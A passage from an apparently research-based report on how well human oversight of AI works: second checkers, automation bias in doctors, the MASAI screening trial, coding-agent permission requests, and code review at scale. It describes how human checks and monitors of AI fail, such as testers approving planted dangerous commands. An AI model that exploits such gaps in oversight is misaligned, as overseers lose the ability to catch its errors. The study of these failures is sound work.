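Cymek also reviews earlier studies, including experiments in a simulated chemical plant. In two of these experiments, people handled three tasks at once, one of which was checking the quality of chemicals. Second checkers who could not see their partner's results checked as much as people working alone. Those who could see the results of a highly reliable partner checked much less and missed more defects. They did not spend the time they saved on the other task for which they alone were responsible. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

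| Task | What the second checker saw | Other tasks at the same time | Effect on the second checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | Robot's marks, with 5 of 24 missing in the last block | No | Searched as much but found fewer defects |
| Simulated breast screening, blinded | Nothing | No | No loss |
| Simulated breast screening, not blinded | Correct marks, then none at all | No | No clear loss in detection, fewer false alarms |
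| Chemical plant, blinded | Nothing | Yes | No loss |
| Chemical plant, not blinded | Reliable partner's results | Yes | Checked less and missed more |

Seeing a first reviewer's result affects the second reviewer most when the first has been reliable. In another study, people who checked a document after a highly reliable reviewer spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable reviewer did not. When inspectors looked for cracks and pores in copper, telling them that their partner was very experienced did not change how many flaws they found. The partner had caught only 66% of the flaws, so the inspectors could see that their own work was needed. People seem to judge a partner more by the errors they find in the partner's work than by the partner's reputation. This is a problem for overseeing a good AI system, because reviewers rarely find errors in its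 work.

The pattern of errors may also explain why students in the circuit-board experiment missed more defects than people working alone, while Cymek's second inspectors showed no clear loss. The robot kept marking most defects in the last block, so nothing suggested that it had become less reliable, whereas Cymek's scripted partner stopped marking anything. Second inspectors started to cover slightly more of each image in that block, perhaps because they noticed that something had changed. A reviewer is probably more likely to notice that an AI system has broken down than to notice one mistake in otherwise good work.

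Competing tasks probably make second checkers slack off more, since people under a heavy workload rely more on a partner or a machine. But the chemical-plant and breast-screening experiments differed in other ways too. In the chemical plant, an alert indicated only that a product was faulty, so the second checker had to go through all the measurements to confirm it, whereas the marks on the breast-screening images showed exactly where to look. The breast-screening task was also so hard that people working alone missed most targets, so second inspectors had good reason to believe they could contribute.

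Blinding avoids the loss that comes from seeing a reliable partner's answer, but it requires the second person to do the whole job again. It also doesn't help when two people work at the same time and each assumes the other is checking. In another chemical-plant experiment that Cymek reviews, pairs monitored an automated system together. Each person checked so much less that the pair verified no more of the system's decisions than one person alone. Two aviation studies likewise found that crews of two detected no more automation failures than individuals.

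Evidence from actual breast screening is mixed but slightly favours blinded checks. Cymek cites a Dutch study in which radiologists who did not see each other's findings detected marginally more cancers than those who did, with slightly more false alarms. If an AI tool is usually right, a practical compromise would be to have people answer a random sample of cases before seeing its output. They would still do the full work on those cases, and the firm would learn how often they find errors that the tool missed.

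### Normal operation and failure

Whether a machine helps depends on how often it fails and how people perform when it does. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) brought together 18 experiments on this question to compare lower and higher degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it takes over later stages of a task, such as choosing an action, or does more of the work within a stage.

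Higher degrees of automation improved performance and reduced people's workload while the automation worked. When it failed, people with more automation performed worse and were less aware of the situation. The harm was most likely to appear once the machine moved from analysing information to selecting an action. This gives some support to Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's advice to be more cautious about automating decisions than about automating the gathering and analysis of information.

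But a machine that stays on the analysis side of that line can still be unsafe. The circuit-board robot only marked defects and left the final decision to the student, yet students who worked with it overlooked more of the defects it missed than people who had no robot. The line that Onnasch and colleagues found is an average across different tasks, and 18 experiments are too few to show exactly where it lies in any one of them.

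In the circuit-board experiment, the robot's benefit when it worked could outweigh the harm when it failed. When the robot marked a defect, the student and robot together caught it almost every time, compared with about 80% for a student working alone. When the robot missed a defect, the student caught it 66% of the time, compared with 85% for a student working alone. The gain is about 20 percentage points and the loss about 19, so using the robot would catch more defects overall unless it missed more than about half of them. Students would soon lose trust in a robot that missed that many, and would probably stop relying on it.

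This calculation treats every defect as equally harmful, which may be wrong if a machine tends to miss the most dangerous ones. A coding agent might fix hundreds of small bugs and introduce one serious security flaw that a developer working alone would have avoided. The number of bugs would fall even if the program became less safe.

How far such results apply to current AI tools also depends on when the errors occur. The students in the circuit-board experiment saw 240 images before the robot's first miss. People whose AI system makes a visible mistake every day have more reason to stay alert, at least to that kind of mistake. That experiment more closely resembles working with a system that performs well for months and then makes a new kind of error.

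## Controlled experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Researchers usually test AI advice by giving the same cases to people working alone, to the AI alone, and to people who can see the AI's answer. Suppose that doctors alone diagnose 70% of cases correctly, the AI alone 90%, and doctors with the AI 82%. Doctors with the AI then score 12 points higher than doctors alone, but 8 points lower than the AI alone. Researchers call the 12-point gain human augmentation, and speak of synergy only when the pair beats both the person and the AI. A hospital needs to know about augmentation when deciding whether to give its doctors an AI tool, but it needs the comparison with the AI alone when deciding whether a doctor must approve the tool's answers.

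Neither comparison shows what people do when the AI is wrong, so some experiments include deliberately wrong advice. The harm researchers measure depends on what they compare this advice with. If doctors are right in 70% of cases without advice, 90% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice, then wrong advice lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points compared with no advice and by 40 compared with correct advice.

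### Better than people alone, worse than the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about three-quarters of people without it. But people with AI did 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

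| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better partner (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People chose among fixed options | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as a text or image | 0.19 |
| The person was stronger alone | 0.46 |
| The AI was stronger alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work involves both coming up with an idea, which people may do better, and filling in routine details, which AI does well. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final decision.

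Whether the people or the AI performed better alone made the biggest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. People who are worse than the AI can't tell which of its answers to reject, so deferring to it can be rational.

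When the AI was stronger, people who used it still beat people alone by 0.74. They fell short of the AI alone by 0.54, so the two figures together suggest that they closed a little over half of the gap between people alone and the AI. The AI therefore helped people a lot in the same experiments where their involvement reduced accuracy.

These averages treat minor and fatal errors the same. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that firms sometimes keep a person in charge for legal, ethical or safety reasons, in which case the relevant question is how to help that person.

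### Later experiments with generative AI

Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better partner, by 0.35. Excluding experiments with outlying results reduces that shortfall to 0.20.

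Only 171 of the 1,955 results, or about 9%, include a comparison with the AI alone. Most research on generative AI therefore measures whether it helps people, but can't show whether people working with the AI do better than the AI alone.

The 2024 analysis found that where people were stronger than the AI, adding the AI produced a large gain over people alone, but the newer data did not show a large gain. Pairs did better in the newer data when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had tried. These are exploratory comparisons between different experiments, so something other than the division of labour may explain the better results. The AI agents may also have made mistakes, although a second AI model rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors. Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger independent audits.

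Medical trials show the same pattern. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 American doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial on managing patients' care, in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer and did no better than GPT-4 alone.

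People also often make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. On one measure of accuracy, the AI outperformed 78% of them, yet on average they did no better with its help. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the experiment, attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning the radiologists gave the AI's answers too little weight. Telling people to be more sceptical of AI could make this neglect worse.

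### When the machine is much better than its checker

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, did much better than general physicians in a study using simulated consultations. Microsoft's earlier *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) had described the design. The doctor or the AI asks questions and orders tests step by step, and the simulation adds up the cost. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI found the right diagnosis 83% of the time. According to 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the doctors were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without them. On cases from American emergency departments, the AI was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%.

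The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, because specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult, as 박 notes. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Microsoft compared doctors with the AI but did not test doctors checking the AI. Still, its figures show how hard that job could be. Suppose a doctor with the 36% success rate reviews the AI's diagnoses of the hardest cases, and their errors are independent. Only the doctor would be right in about 6% of cases, and only the AI in about 53%. When they disagree and one of them is right, it would be the doctor about one time in ten, or slightly less than one time in five on the emergency cases.

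But a doctor can reject a wrong diagnosis without finding the right one. For example, a doctor who would never have thought of a rare tropical infection can still reject it after noticing that the patient has never left Norway.

### What people do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, recruited between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

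The doctors who received flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. They also put the right diagnosis first less often, by an adjusted 18.3 points. If the scores average all six cases and the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, the loss in those three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

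No group in this trial worked without AI, so part of the loss may simply be due to the absence of correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated diagnostic study, 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

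| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation from 2026, gave 20 trainee radiologists written breast-imaging cases with risk estimates from a language model. Those further along in their training were much less susceptible to automation bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. The exact figure means little with so few trainees, but the direction agrees with the mammogram experiment. In that experiment, however, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more often than not when the suggestion was wrong.

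The experiments with planted errors use far more of them than a good AI system would make. If performance is 28 points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, and the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the average loss is only 1.4 points. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with a more realistic error rate. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 predictions shown to pathologists, or 2.3%. Pathologists adopted a wrong answer and did worse as a result in 12 cases, or 0.2% of all predictions and a tenth of the wrong ones.

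A tenth is much less than the mammogram experiment suggests. The pathologists may have been better at spotting errors, but an AI's natural errors also tend to fall on hard cases. If a pathologist would have made the same mistake alone, following the AI does no additional harm, so the count of harmful adoptions excludes such cases. Planted errors can fall on easy cases, which a doctor is more likely to get right alone. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to how much harm a good system adds, but the pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other nine-tenths of its errors.

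### Judging before seeing the advice

One proposed remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this with 70 American doctors, using the same cases as the 2024 trial of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion from the start. Others wrote their own answers first and pasted them into the AI, which gave its opinion and then compared the two.

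Doctors who judged first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion from the start scored 85%. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, but the doctors who judged first did significantly worse, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient. The AI alone averaged 87%.

Everett and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the AI did not reliably analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, although they had instructed it to. In a sample of cases where the AI had received the doctor's answer, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not received a doctor's answer. Having the doctor answer first was meant to keep the doctor independent, but it made the AI less independent. *Clinician input steers AI toward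 accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same risk, that a model repeats a doctor's view as though it had reached it independently. A simple fix would be to run the AI on the case alone and show its answer only after the doctor has written one.

Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so their trial shows little about whether judging first helps people resist it when it is wrong. On the key decisions, doctors who judged first scored higher after seeing the AI's opinion in 52 cases and lower in 12.

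*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 doctors working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors gave up their correct answer 17 times, or 35%. Writing down an answer first therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will keep it. The study can't show whether doing so makes people more likely to keep it, because every doctor answered before seeing the AI's advice.

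### Explanations and sources

Explanations are meant to help people spot the AI's errors, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI advice made doctors less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

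But the 2026 analysis found that people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations. Both results could be true, because an explanation that makes people follow the AI more often will raise their average score if the AI is usually right, even if it also makes them follow more of its errors.

Chanda and colleagues show this with cited sources. The doctors rated whether each source supported the AI's answer. The table covers the cases where one of the two was right and the other wrong.

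| | Doctor adopted the AI's answer when it was right | Doctor gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one source seemed to support the AI | 77% | 65% | 12 points |
| No source seemed to support it | 34% | 8% | 26 points |

When a source seemed to support the AI, doctors changed their minds almost as readily when the AI was wrong as when it was right. By the rubber-stamp test, the sources made doctors worse at checking the AI. Trusting those answers was still reasonable, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most doctors found a supporting source and on 66% of the others.

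These percentages are based on few cases. There were only 23 in which a source seemed to support a wrong AI answer that contradicted a doctor's correct one. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign supportive sources at random, so a doctor who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have been more inclined to think the source supported it.

How hard the answer is to check may matter more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to AI more when its output was harder to verify. A link to the exact sentence in a treatment guideline might therefore help more than a fluent paragraph of reasoning, although this needs its own trial.

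### Confidence scores

If an AI reported accurately how sure it was, people could save their effort for its doubtful answers. In the 2024 analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. The X-ray experiment suggests that this average might hide differences between cases. AI help worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain predictions from the AI made radiologists perform worse.

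Rajpurkar therefore proposes that the AI read the X-rays it is confident about and radiologists read the rest, seeing the AI's answer only when they are unsure. This fits the finding that pairs do better when they split the work. But it also removes the human check from every case where the AI is confident, so any mistakes it made there would reach the patient unless someone also reviewed a sample of those cases.

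### Accountability

Holding people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick held some participants in a simulated flight task accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants missed fewer events that the automation failed to report, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions, than the other participants did.

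In an earlier simulator experiment with professional pilots, the same group found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Both experiments long predate language models. Accountability also can't give people knowledge they lack. A doctor who will have to justify a decision may check the AI's answer more carefully, but someone with no way to judge the answer might find following the AI easier to defend than overruling it.

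### Training

All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course on AI, so general training did not prevent the harm. It may still have reduced the harm, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that training may increase the benefit doctors get from language models. That would be compatible with the Pakistani result, because learning to use good advice is different from learning to recognise bad advice.

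Letting people experience the machine's failures looks more promising. In 2008 the psychologists Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting its diagnoses. The experiment was small, and its results were clearer for how much people checked than for how many errors they caught.

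For language models, the equivalent would be to show doctors real mistakes made by the system they use and then test them on new ones. The training would need regular updates, because a new version of the model may make different mistakes from the ones doctors have learned to look for.

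## Records of human checks on AI in everyday use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few hours, and a participant who overlooked an error harmed nobody. Records from everyday work cover radiologists, colonoscopists and programmers, often for months, which gives habits time to form. But these records often don't show whether the AI was right. A hospital usually finds out if a woman it cleared had breast cancer, because she eventually falls ill, but a software company may never find out that a change its reviewer approved contained a security flaw.

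### One radiologist or two

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI could pick out the few women who need the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the AI-supported procedure:

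1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious places on the image, but radiologists had instructions to turn the marks on only after reading the image themselves.
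4. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations. Radiologists were to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists made every final decision and could take difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues. The last two rows of the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which gives the trial's final results after two years of follow-up.

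| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In one trial, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Cancers appearing between screenings fell by 12%, which could be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim of ruling out a rise of more than 20%.

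The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening than the other group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer between screenings (about 82 compared with 93). Most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found within two years otherwise. Finding them early may well save lives, since most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some might never have caused harm, although Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

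The saving in work was large. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues estimated in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that, for the first 80,000 women, it came to 4.6 months of one radiologist's time at 50 examinations an hour. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so this may shorten queues without anyone losing a job, but it still means less human work for each woman screened.

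### Why this differs from approving every result

In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI's score determined how much additional human attention each one received. In an approval system, by contrast, the radiologist would accept or refuse a verdict issued by the AI. Lång and colleagues reported how the additional attention was distributed among the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

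| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

In standard screening, a second radiologist finds a cancer in about one in 200 examinations. In the group that second radiologists examined in MASAI, the rate was one in 14, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. Lång and colleagues also showed radiologists the scores to bias them, hoping they would be more willing to recall women with high scores and less willing to recall women with low ones.

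The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group, turning down about 400 of the AI's 655 strongest warnings. In the earlier figures, 136 of the 189 women they recalled from this group had cancer. Someone who approved every warning would have sent several hundred more women for tests, most of them probably healthy. A full test of whether the radiologists rubber-stamped the AI's scores would also need the number of women in this group whom they cleared and who later developed cancer.

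MASAI shows that the whole arrangement worked better than double reading, but not how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced the scores, the marks and the single readings together. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to that comparison. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI without a first reader found 2% fewer. Both results counted as no worse than double reading. In that trial too, people still filtered out false alarms, because two radiologists reviewed the cases the AI found suspicious before anyone recalled the patient.

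A screening programme could reduce its workload by no longer having people read images that the AI scores from 1 to 7. In the early MASAI figures, this would have saved about 30,000 readings and missed six cancers. It would also have removed the easiest way to notice if a software update made the AI start giving cancers low scores.

Lång and colleagues warned that radiologists might come to rely too much on the AI as they gained confidence in it. There was no sign of this during the trial. The AI group found 20% more cancers than the control group in the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI, partly because follow-up tests told them which of its warnings were right. Chance could also explain the rise. All 16 radiologists worked at one unit with one AI system, and most had more than five years' experience,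 so a less experienced team might do worse.

### Colonoscopists working without their AI

MASAI measured radiologists while they had the AI's help, but Bainbridge's argument about lost skill concerns people who suddenly have to manage without such help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to that by examining how doctors who regularly used AI in colonoscopies performed when it was off. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the software can mark possible ones on the video as the camera moves.

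Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* describes a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the centres introduced it and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than the observed 6 points.

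The main objection to the study is that it compared two periods. Once the centres had AI, they used it in randomly chosen examinations, so doctors could not reserve it for difficult patients. But patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period, and there were no centres without AI to show whether detection would have fallen anyway. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but this can't correct for busier clinics or other changes. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a reason for further research rather than an established effect.

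Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, because they were used to the software pointing things out. The study ended in March 2022, only about three months after the centres introduced the software, which seems a short time to lose skill built up over 2,000 procedures. Following the doctors after the AI was switched off for good could separate the two explanations, because attention might return within days, whereas lost skill would need retraining.

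The fall may also have mattered less to patients than it appears. The Hospitalist reports that among patients with an adenoma, doctors found an average of 0.22 advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) before AI was introduced and 0.28 afterwards. Multiplying these averages by the share of patients with an adenoma gives about 6.3 advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. The doctors seem to have missed more of the less dangerous growths. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second, too few to compare.

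However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the AI software.

A hospital would also have to weigh any loss in detection when the AI is off against the gain when it is on. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites two randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If gains of that size came with a 6-point loss when the AI was off, detection would still improve overall unless the AI was off in more than about 60% to 70% of examinations. But doctors who search less carefully may also find fewer of the adenomas that the AI misses, even when they are using it.

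### Permission requests from coding agents

Users of coding agents rarely learn whether their decisions were right, whereas doctors can check theirs by sending tissue to a laboratory. By default, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked users for permission before acting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

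Many users also stop receiving the requests as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to beginners approving each step, so that they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

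That may be true, but an interruption prevents damage only if it comes in time. The change may also have little to do with oversight. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of the study, notes that some users may just be changing the default settings to ones they prefer. People who dislike letting an agent run alone may also quit long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

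An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users approve requests without looking, because most requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and Anthropic infers from the contrast that users examine plans more closely than requests. But users can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to harm, such as that it builds the wrong feature first, so they may reject more plans because they find more to object to.

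The gap used in the rubber-stamp test is a better measure, but researchers can only measure it with requests they already know are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, and 86.4% approved it. If they approved harmless requests at the usual 97%, the gap between the two approval rates was about 11 percentage points, which is close to approving everything without checking. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

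Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI system checks each action and blocks those it considers risky.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed, but would have refused about 16 if testers and auto mode made their mistakes independently. Requiring a person to approve everything that auto mode allowed would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have kept all those approval requests.

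Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, and the testers' own code was not at risk. The results also omit how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same test, so a system that blocked everything would look perfect. Still, the testers' low refusal rate is hard to dismiss, because they were professionals and the commands were obviously dangerous.

Anthropic's records from real sessions support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, which could produce this difference even if they checked well.

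In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Such reviews may work better than the experiment suggests, since someone who gets one request a week about a live database won't have approved 50 others right before it.

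### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Even when nobody checks a coding agent's individual actions, another programmer may review the finished code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output within a year, measured by accepted pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) per engineer. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

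The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

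These percentages don't show how much the amount of unreviewed code grew, because they leave out the rise in volume. Including that rise gives roughly the following figures for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
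| Total | 100 | 310 |

People at the company did more reviews than before, including more with written comments. But the number of pull requests that no person looked at rose about ninefold.

Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, usually because it had caused trouble, fell slightly. Possible explanations are that the missing human reviews had rarely caught serious faults, that the AI reviewers caught them instead, or that the AI was writing better code by the end.

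The number of undone changes is also a crude measure of quality. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and they won't undo a change because of a security flaw they haven't found. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, because their data don't cover defects, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, so neither silent approvals nor a high approval rate proves that reviewers are rubber-stamping. When people did review AI-written code, they seem to have engaged with it. After adjusting for author, month and size, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. The company could test how reliable the silent approvals are by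 planting a few faulty changes and counting how many are approved, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

Other firms may see smaller increases in output, because this company put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. But a firm whose output grows faster than its number of reviewers will reach the limit on review time calculated earlier. This company responded by accepting more code without human review, which managers would not have noticed if they watched only the number of accepted pull requests.

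### A human step designed to shrink

At this company, the share of code that people reviewed fell as output grew. An organisation could instead plan such a reduction in advance. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI prescribes acne creams without a doctor's visit, and human review shrinks in three stages:

- **First 100 patients:** a physician approves every prescription.
- **Up to the 500th patient:** a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
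- **After that:** a physician checks a weekly sample.

Each stage protects patients differently. Approval can stop a wrong prescription before the patient uses it. Later review can only correct the mistake, although with an acne cream there is usually time to do so. Checking a weekly sample does little for patients whose cases aren't in the sample, but it can reveal that the AI is making too many mistakes.

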